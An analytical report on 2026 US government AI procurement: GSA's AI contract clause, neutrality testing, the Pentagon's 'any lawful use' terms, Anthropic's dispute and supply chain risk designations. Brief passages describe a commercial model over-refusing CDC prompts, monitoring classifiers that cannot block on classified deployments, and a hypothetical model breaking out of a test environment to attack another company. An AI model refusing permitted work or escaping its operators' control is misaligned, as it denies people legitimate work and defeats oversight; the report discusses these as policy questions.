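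The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose." This closely resembled the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, but would have applied to purchases through GSA. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies." GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. But a model often refuses requests because of its training, and a supplier may be unable to remove such a refusal without retraining it.

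The draft clause also limited suppliers to American AI systems, with no components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled. The government could run its own tests of a system's bias and truthfulness without disclosing the test data or methods. The clause would override the supplier's commercial terms. Agencies and suppliers could agree to change the license in an individual order, but the draft did not provide for changes to the neutrality terms or the rule on foreign AI.

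The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, called the foreign-component ban "overly broad." Even US-based companies use overseas developers, foreign training data and open-source components from around the world. Taken literally, the ban could have excluded most of the frontier models that GSA had just made available.

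GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and held a public listening session on July 14. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA backed away from the "any lawful Government purpose" license, added protection for trade secrets, and required the government to give contractors notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause. GSA also replaced the foreign-component ban with a duty to maximize the use of models from US companies. But it added a complicated flow-down scheme with four companion clauses, one each for developers, operators, integrators and service providers.

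Industry groups still objected. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC, 2026). BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause to apply only to model developers, because most service providers probably could not comply. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," a principle that GSA largely adopted.

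### The final text

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, with an effective date of October 19. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley wrote in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to bring the clause into the Schedule on November 6.

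The table compares the March draft with the final clause, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), Will and others describe it.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| License | Irrevocable for the contract's duration, for "any lawful Government purpose" | A license to use the model |
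| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must maximize the use of US-developed and US-operated systems |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to keep the system neutral and nonpartisan | Reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's share of shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, if the contract ends over a neutrality violation | Up to 25 percent of the affected order, after any termination for cause |

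Most of the changes favor suppliers, but the government's right to suspend use became broader. On a $2 million order, the cap limits a supplier's liability for shutdown costs to $500,000.

The license is the most important change for developers with usage policies. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the government's right simply as a license to use the model. The final clause still overrides any commercial term that conflicts with it, so the license's exact wording matters. A license for every lawful purpose would cancel a developer's ban on, for example, domestic surveillance, but the ban could survive a plain license to use the model, since the two may not conflict.

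The clause applies only if the government is buying something in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Chatbots, agents and AI document tools can all qualify. Unless a contracting officer specifies otherwise, the clause does not apply if the contractor uses AI only in its own back office or if the language model is incidental to the product. It will be hard to decide whether AI is a "material feature" of ordinary office software, such as a word processor with one AI button.

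GSA dropped the four companion clauses and instead requires contractors to pass the terms to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI, to the extent that the subcontractor handles government data. Contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign origin and control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, or for other open-source components. Models with only their weights published do not qualify for this exception. This excludes many of the best-known open models, because their developers usually keep the training data private.

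A supplier must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model. If the provider decides to retire the model, the supplier must tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the provider and must use best efforts to provide access to the successor. A change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance requires notice within seven calendar days.

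The supplier must report any security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until it resolves the problem. It must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually learning of it.

The government owns the data it puts into the model, the model's outputs, and any custom version built for it. The supplier keeps the underlying model and its existing technology, but it may not train on government data without express permission. GSA defined "government usage context" to cover records that reveal how the government works. For example, if an agency suddenly sent thousands of questions about one company, the usage records could expose an investigation even without the text of the questions.

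MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that suppliers must offer "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and for tracing what the system did. When a system searches documents or works through several steps, users must be able to see a summary of the recorded steps. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning, which would be hard to do reliably.

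### A document tool built on another company's model

Suppose a small software company sells an agency a tool that summarizes case files and drafts letters. The tool sends each file to a frontier model that runs on the developer's servers. The clause applies because the AI is a material feature of the tool and government data goes into it. Because the developer handles that data, the software company, as the contractor, must pass the relevant terms on to the developer.

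The contractor can meet some of its duties with its own staff and software, but others depend on what the developer will do or disclose.

| Duty | What the contractor can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data separate and in approved locations | Control its own storage and user accounts | The same controls on the model's servers |
| Do not train on government data | Keep the files out of its own training | An enforceable promise, and settings that honor it |
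| Give notice of model changes | Report changes that it plans itself | Early warning of updates and retirements |
| Report weaker guardrails or more bias | Test the tool regularly | Information about changes that its tests miss |
| Report security incidents | Monitor its own systems | Prompt notice of breaches at the developer |
| Disclose changes made for foreign governments | Describe its own changes | The developer's answer about the underlying model |
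| Make reasonable efforts at accuracy | Write careful instructions and supply good source documents | Sound training and information about known weaknesses |
| Show the steps the tool took | Log searches and the documents it retrieved | Records of steps taken inside the developer's service |
| Delete everything at the end | Erase its own copies | Deletion of copies, caches and backups on the developer's servers |

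The contractor remains responsible for the whole contract, including the parts it cannot see. GSA requires only "best efforts" at vetting subcontractors, which the contractor can show with signed statements and existing security certifications. Good vetting may be a defense if something unexpected happens, but it will not get the contractor information that the developer refuses to disclose.

If the developer announces that it will retire the model, the contractor must tell the agency within a week and then test a replacement, which may summarize the same file differently. If the developer loosens a safety filter without announcing it, the contractor may not know there is a change to report. A sensible contractor would negotiate a right to early warnings from the developer before bidding, but a small company has little leverage over a frontier developer. A large cloud provider could probably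 get better terms.

The contractor could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The model's developer would then never handle government data, so the contractor would have nobody to pass those duties on to. The contractor would control updates, storage and deletion, but it would also be answerable for a model whose training it cannot fully inspect. The rules on foreign origin would still apply to the contractor.

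An agency that orders the tool through GSA must still include the contract terms that M-26-04 requires on the two principles. The same tool could therefore have to meet both GSA's mild "reasonable efforts" standard and a stricter neutrality clause from the agency that uses it. The developer would have to supply the acceptable use policy and the model card, while the contractor could provide the feedback inbox and describe its own additions.

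### How could anyone measure neutrality?

One method Vought mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester asks the model for a speech supporting a higher minimum wage, then for one opposing it, and does the same for many other issues. The tester compares how often the model refuses each side, how long and persuasive the speeches are, and how many warnings it adds. These comparisons can reveal a problem, such as a model that readily writes one side's speeches but lectures the user about the other.

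This works reasonably well for requests to argue a case but badly for factual questions, where the two principles can conflict. If one party's favorite claim is false and the other's is accurate, a truthful model should reject the first and accept the second, yet a simple balance score would count the difference as bias. Somebody has to decide which questions are matters of fact and which are opinion, and that decision is often political.

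M-26-04 sets no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves, which lets each choose tests that suit its model. Government testing would be more independent, and GSA's final clause reserves the right to assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content." Secret tests, which GSA proposed in March, would be harder to game, but vendors could not check whether they were fair.

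In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and that people would read it differently. In the same article, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said GSA's cuts reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was much less open to political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Their criticisms of the general principle are persuasive. Agencies could more realistically measure compliance with a narrow requirement, such as writing letters for and against a bill with equal willingness, and could put that kind of test in a solicitation.

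### What counts as a breach

A single bad answer is unlikely to breach the executive order's neutrality principle. The ban on partisan judgments covers what developers *intentionally* encode, and bias that a model absorbs from its training data is not obviously intentional. M-26-04 reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct identified problems. The Pentagon's written notice and 15-business-day reply period fit this approach because they let the contractor explain or fix the output first.

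GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard also concerns how the supplier designed, trained and configured the model. A contractor that tested its tool, fixed the problems it found and kept records would have a good defense even if the tool later produced embarrassing output. Missing a notice deadline is a much clearer violation, and probably the one most contractors should worry about.

The government can pressure a supplier without proving a breach. The GSA clause lets it suspend use of the model at any time, and most contracts let it decline to renew. For a company whose revenue depends on use, a long suspension may hurt nearly as much as termination. The narrower neutrality wording therefore protects suppliers better from claims of breach than from losing business.

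### How a supplier can contest a clause

The changes to GSA's clause between March and September show that comments on a draft can lead to revisions, although GSA did not withdraw the rule as Palantir had asked. Companies will have another chance to seek changes during the formal rulemaking.

Once an agency issues a solicitation, a prospective bidder that cannot get the terms changed by asking can file a bid protest with the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims. The bidder must generally challenge terms it can see in the solicitation before bids are due, rather than after it loses. GAO normally decides within 100 days and can recommend that the agency change the solicitation. The protester might argue that a clause restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify, that it is too vague to price, or that it departs unlawfully from commercial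 practice.

The agency could usually defend a data safeguard easily, but a neutrality clause with no test or threshold looks more vulnerable because bidders cannot tell what they have to deliver. The agency could probably answer that objection by adding a test, and the executive order would still require it to ask for neutrality.

After signing, a contractor has to bring disputes under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. It submits a claim to the contracting officer and can appeal the decision to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. It usually has to keep working in the meantime. If the government terminates the contract for default or cause, it has to justify that decision. If it fails, the termination usually becomes one for the government's convenience, which pays the contractor for work done but not for the profits it expected. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At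 Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports proposed rules on terminations and protests, so parts of this procedure may change.

The developer in the document-tool example has fewer options. Without a government contract or bid, it generally cannot file a protest or claim itself. It has to persuade the contractor to bring the case, refuse the flow-down terms, or stop supplying the model for federal work. Refusing gives the developer leverage if the model is hard to replace.

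### Little of this concerns catastrophic risk

These terms mostly protect the government from slanted answers, leaked data and dependence on one vendor. Neither M-26-04 nor the main provisions of GSA's clause require a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape its operators' control. They also set no level of danger at which an agency must stop using a model. Vought mentions red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as a way to find bias.

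A few provisions could still help. Model cards often report dangerous-capability tests, so agencies may receive those results anyway. GSA's right to test for "safety" is broad enough to cover more than bias, and the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails could alert an agency that a developer had relaxed its protections against misuse. The human oversight term would matter more as agencies adopt agents that act on their own. But no one needs the government's approval to weaken a guardrail, and an agency could go up to a week without knowing about a serious change.

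The incident rule has the largest gap. A supplier must report a security problem that threatens government data in a model it uses for the contract. If the developer's most advanced model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company without putting government data at risk, the rule would not require a report. GSA's March draft might have increased some dangers, since an agency could have demanded outputs that a developer's safety policy prohibited.

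## Who decides permitted uses in military AI contracts

GSA backed away from its license for "any lawful Government purpose" about three months after proposing it, but the Pentagon has kept its own version. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted such terms for classified work, and only Anthropic has refused. The value of any limit a developer negotiates depends heavily on where the model runs and who can see how the military uses it.

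### Training, monitoring and contract terms

A developer can restrict what customers do with a model through its training, monitoring software that runs alongside it, or a usage policy in the customer's contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic uses all three for Claude and that they are much weaker on a military network.

AI companies train models to refuse certain requests. These refusals are built into the model's weights, so they work wherever the model is deployed, without the company's involvement. But a model usually cannot verify who is asking or under what authority, so it may refuse legitimate requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it. For national security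 customers, Anthropic trains separate Claude Gov models, which are better at handling classified material that the commercial versions may refuse to process.

Monitoring software checks for signs of misuse, often using classifiers, which are programs that sort or score requests and answers. On the commercial version of Claude, this software works in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version of this software that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

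An AI company can enforce its usage policy only through the contract. Anthropic would have to learn of a violation from someone else, and its remedy would be legal, such as ending the agreement.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, states that the company can influence how its models work for the military only before deployment. Once Claude is on a classified network, only its training still shapes its answers. Anthropic cannot adjust those answers because a deployed model does not change, so the company has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also run their own tests on each model before approving it.

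A developer that runs the model on servers it controls is in a stronger position because it can keep its classifiers running, update them and, as a last resort, cut off access. Who hosts the model may therefore matter as much as what the contract prohibits.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), the memorandum that introduced "any lawful use," is mostly about speed. Hegseth issued it with two companion memoranda and then gave a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, he ordered seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of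 imperfect alignment," meaning the risks of models that do not reliably do what people intend.

Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to add the "any lawful use" term to contracts.

This instruction covers contract terms and mostly does not address how the model is trained. Hegseth objected to "ideological 'tuning'" that makes a model less truthful, but he did not tell developers to remove every trained refusal. A company could therefore accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests, unless another contract term prohibited it.

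He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion." To meet that target, the Pentagon needs a continuing relationship with the developer rather than a one-time purchase, so a dispute over terms is more serious for both sides.

### What "lawful" depends on

An "any lawful use" clause relies on the rest of the law to define permitted uses instead of listing them. Different institutions control different parts of that law.

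The firmest limits come from the Constitution and laws passed by Congress, which the Pentagon cannot change on its own. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get court approval before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the armed forces in domestic law enforcement.

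Other limits are easier to change. Executive Order 12333 sets ground rules for the intelligence agencies, and a President can amend it without Congress. The main policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires testing and, for some systems, approval by senior officials. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise it.

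If a Secretary loosened the directive, an "any lawful use" contract would immediately cover whatever the new version allowed, without the developer being asked. Hegseth's memorandum makes this a practical concern. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the barriers to remove. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, but he told the Pentagon's AI office to align all existing AI policy with the new strategy.

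### Anthropic's negotiation with the Pentagon

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was one of four such agreements. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that Biddle's news organization obtained through a lawsuit. Many pages are heavily redacted, but the papers show that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting."

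Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat those limits as a security problem at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in place.

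The Pentagon's position changed in the fall of 2025, when it and Anthropic began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The platform launched on December 9 with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

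From December 4 until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, his main objection was that existing law had not been written with AI in mind, though he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On January 15, six days after Hegseth's memorandum, he sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails, which he said were based on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

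Michael gave a different account of the talks in a court declaration, stating that Anthropic's leaders had told officials on December 4 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations, and the court found no evidence that the company had asked for any restriction beyond the usage policy. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because a company that offers exceptions to a rule needs some way to grant them, and a commander could reasonably dislike a procedure that includes a phone call to the supplier.

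Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

The two sides met in Washington on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, though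 he accepted that the department makes military decisions. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks that same day and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use the company's system "for all lawful purposes" but sets limits that mostly refer to existing rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Anthropic's limit was stricter because it applied regardless of the Pentagon's policy.

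The original text on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Decoder reported a swift backlash from users and pointed out how broad "all lawful purposes" was. On March 2, OpenAI announced a new clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The ban covers personal data that the government buys commercially, so it probably goes further than the law. But it leaves out unintentional surveillance, and it begins "Consistent with applicable laws," so a government lawyer might read it as adding nothing to those laws. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

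OpenAI puts more weight on how it delivers the model. It runs the system in the cloud, keeps control of its own classifiers and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract does not allow. That argument is sound for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a reliable connection could take instructions from a model in a data center. OpenAI's ability to detect and stop such use is the stronger protection, provided its staff know enough about a classified mission to recognize it.

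OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if those rules change. The published excerpts cite a particular version only for Directive 3000.09. The clause on human control refers simply to "Department policy," so OpenAI's interpretation is open to dispute.

The Pentagon may have wanted changes to OpenAI's model as well. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document containing a request for a version with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording at OpenAI's request. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Biddle had requested only final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. Whichever version the parties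 signed, the request makes sense because a model may still refuse tasks even when the contract permits every lawful use.

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The Next Web reported that more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." In contracts, "should" usually expresses an expectation rather than the duty that "shall" creates. Another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

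Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the contract as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." Based on the reported wording, he is probably right that Google could enforce little.

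On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, which DW listed as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Oracle became the eighth, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The announcement referred to "lawful operational use." The terms may still differ between companies, since one contractor, unnamed in Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, told reporters that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. As of September, the only classified-network contract the government had released was OpenAI's.

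| Developer | Uses allowed | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Safety settings after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 27 | Those its military usage policy permitted | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic had no access |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | OpenAI controls them |
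| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | Lawful use, on similar terms | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### The government's case

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can outlaw an operation or refuse to pay for it, but neither has much influence over a private company's usage policy. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, rather than "unelected tech executives." On this view, a company that sells the military a language model should not get to approve how it is used, just as a missile maker does not get to approve targets.

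The operational argument, which does not depend on distrust of Anthropic, is that commanders need tools that behave predictably, and terms like "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries. If a model picks targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve each one, the developer might call the system autonomous while the Pentagon does not. Somebody would have to settle the disagreement, possibly during a battle. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because an operation that used three models could have to satisfy three usage policies.

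Michael went further in a memorandum of March 2, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence in court did not support him, since the company has no access to deployed models, and the government later backed away from the claim. A weaker version of his concern still has some merit. If the Pentagon replaces its models as often as Hegseth wants, developers will have frequent chances to change what the models refuse. Testing can catch many such changes, but no test covers every prompt. Using several suppliers also helps. When the Google agreement became public, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority.

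Anthropic's lawyers conceded to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and that the company and the Pentagon should not work together if they cannot agree.

### The developer's case

Developers know much about their models that a customer would struggle to find out, such as how they behave in rare situations and what kinds of mistakes they make. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts reflect this by calling for the companies to supply risk forecasts, according to The Intercept, so that the department can avoid "strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the companies' claimed skill at forecasting risk dubious. Her skepticism is reasonable, especially as developers cannot see the classified missions in which their models will operate. But predicting the dangers of future models is much harder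 than knowing that a current model makes too many errors to be trusted with a weapon.

The developer's warning matters more if the military's own checks are weak. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk of civilian harm. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about privately owned systems to monitor them properly. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, but that requirement is less effective when fewer people are available to do the tests.

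Anthropic's case on surveillance depends more on a gap in the law than on technical knowledge. Agencies can often buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts could study only a limited number of people this way, but a model could combine records on millions into individual profiles. Each purchase and search might be lawful even though Congress never considered the result. The government's appeal to democratic control is weakest here, because a use may be lawful only because elected officials have not yet decided whether to allow it.

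The Pentagon accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's March amendment, days after rejecting Anthropic's terms. The limit specifically covers purchased data. Its wording is weaker than a flat ban, but the Pentagon's acceptance suggests that the military can work with some contractual limit on domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, also rest on different kinds of authority. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes the company's statement that "today's frontier AI models" are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better models and convincing tests could answer that objection, and a developer is well placed to judge when they have. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would become stronger as models improved. Knowing how Claude fails gives Anthropic no special authority to decide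 how closely a government may watch its citizens, though the company can decline to sell Claude for that purpose.

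## Excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk

The Pentagon could have ended its dispute with Anthropic over Claude's two limits by buying other companies' models. Hegseth went further and excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk under both section 3252 and FASCSA. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that he had violated section 3252, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under FASCSA. The facts were nearly the same in both cases, and the results differed mainly because the two statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

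### The exclusion powers and ordinary debarment

In 2010, Congress passed what is now section 3252. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lawmakers worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can direct contractors to exclude a particular source or can withhold consent to a subcontract.

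In 2018, FASCSA gave similar powers to the rest of the government through two provisions. Section 4713 of Title 41 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. Section 1323 works through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend orders covering many agencies. Hegseth acted alone, under section 4713.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 | FASCSA, section 1323 |
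|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases | The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, on the council's recommendation |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" | "Any person" |
| Systems covered | National security systems and technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including software and cloud services | The same products, across groups of agencies |
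| Findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, after senior officials report a significant supply chain risk | The council explains the risk and why less intrusive measures are not reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Normally notice and 30 days to respond before the decision | Notice and 30 days to respond to the recommendation |
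| Urgency exception | None, as there is no advance notice to waive | The agency head can act first and hear the supplier afterwards | None |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court, unless the Pentagon limits disclosure | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two statutes have different rules for judicial review. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* when the company filed its petition. Section 3252 has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary trial court. If the Pentagon limits disclosure of a section 3252 determination, the statute bars review in any federal court, although the scope of that bar is open to argument. In Anthropic's case,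 the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

Agencies normally exclude a contractor through suspension or debarment under the FAR. An official can debar a company he or she finds too irresponsible to deal with, for reasons such as fraud, bribery or a serious failure to perform. The official must notify the company of the reasons, consider its answer and usually hold a fact-finding proceeding if important facts are in dispute. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Suspension is shorter and applies while an investigation or legal case continues. The FAR allows agencies to use either measure only to protect the government, never as punishment.

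Debarment would have been poorly suited to Anthropic's case. The FAR does not list declining a proposed contract term as a cause for debarment, though its catch-all for other serious conduct gives officials some discretion. A supply chain designation requires no such misconduct, has no fixed end date, and can take effect before the company knows the reasons. Because suppliers have so few procedural protections, the definition of a supply chain risk becomes the main limit on the power to designate them.

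### February 27 to March 5, 2026

In a post on Friday, February 27, Trump ordered the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude to phase it out within six months, and he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Neither post cited a statute. Read literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Yet he also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

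Civilian agencies acted before the paperwork was complete. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]." The following Monday, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

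The Pentagon's written justification came after the announcement. Under Secretary Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2, the next business day. On March 3 Hegseth signed determinations under section 3252 and section 4713. For the section 4713 determination, he found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, which let him act before hearing from Anthropic. Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. In its brief, Anthropic states that the FASCSA notice reached it on March 4. The determination itself arrived on March 19, ten days after the company sued.

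In a March 5 memo, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and extended the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defense companies. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, so it could not have supported such a broad removal order without FASCSA.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

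Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms would give it an "operational veto." Judge Lin disagreed. In her reading, Congress was concerned with "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms."

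The government's better argument was that Anthropic might someday hide something harmful in a new model, since the company had publicly opposed the Pentagon and one of its executives had questioned a military use of Claude. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If inspection and testing cannot catch everything, the Pentagon has to trust its supplier, and it no longer trusted Anthropic. Courts also usually defer to the military's predictions about security threats.

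Lin answered that every AI model is opaque and that many defense technology vendors could put something harmful in an update. Only the public disagreement set Anthropic apart, and she found nothing connecting that disagreement to sabotage. The statute would hardly limit the Secretary if stubbornness in a negotiation were enough to make a vendor an adversary.

The government also argued that it needed section 3252 to keep Claude out of products sold by other contractors. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not given this reason. She added that the ordinary rules also address this problem. For example, contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial items.

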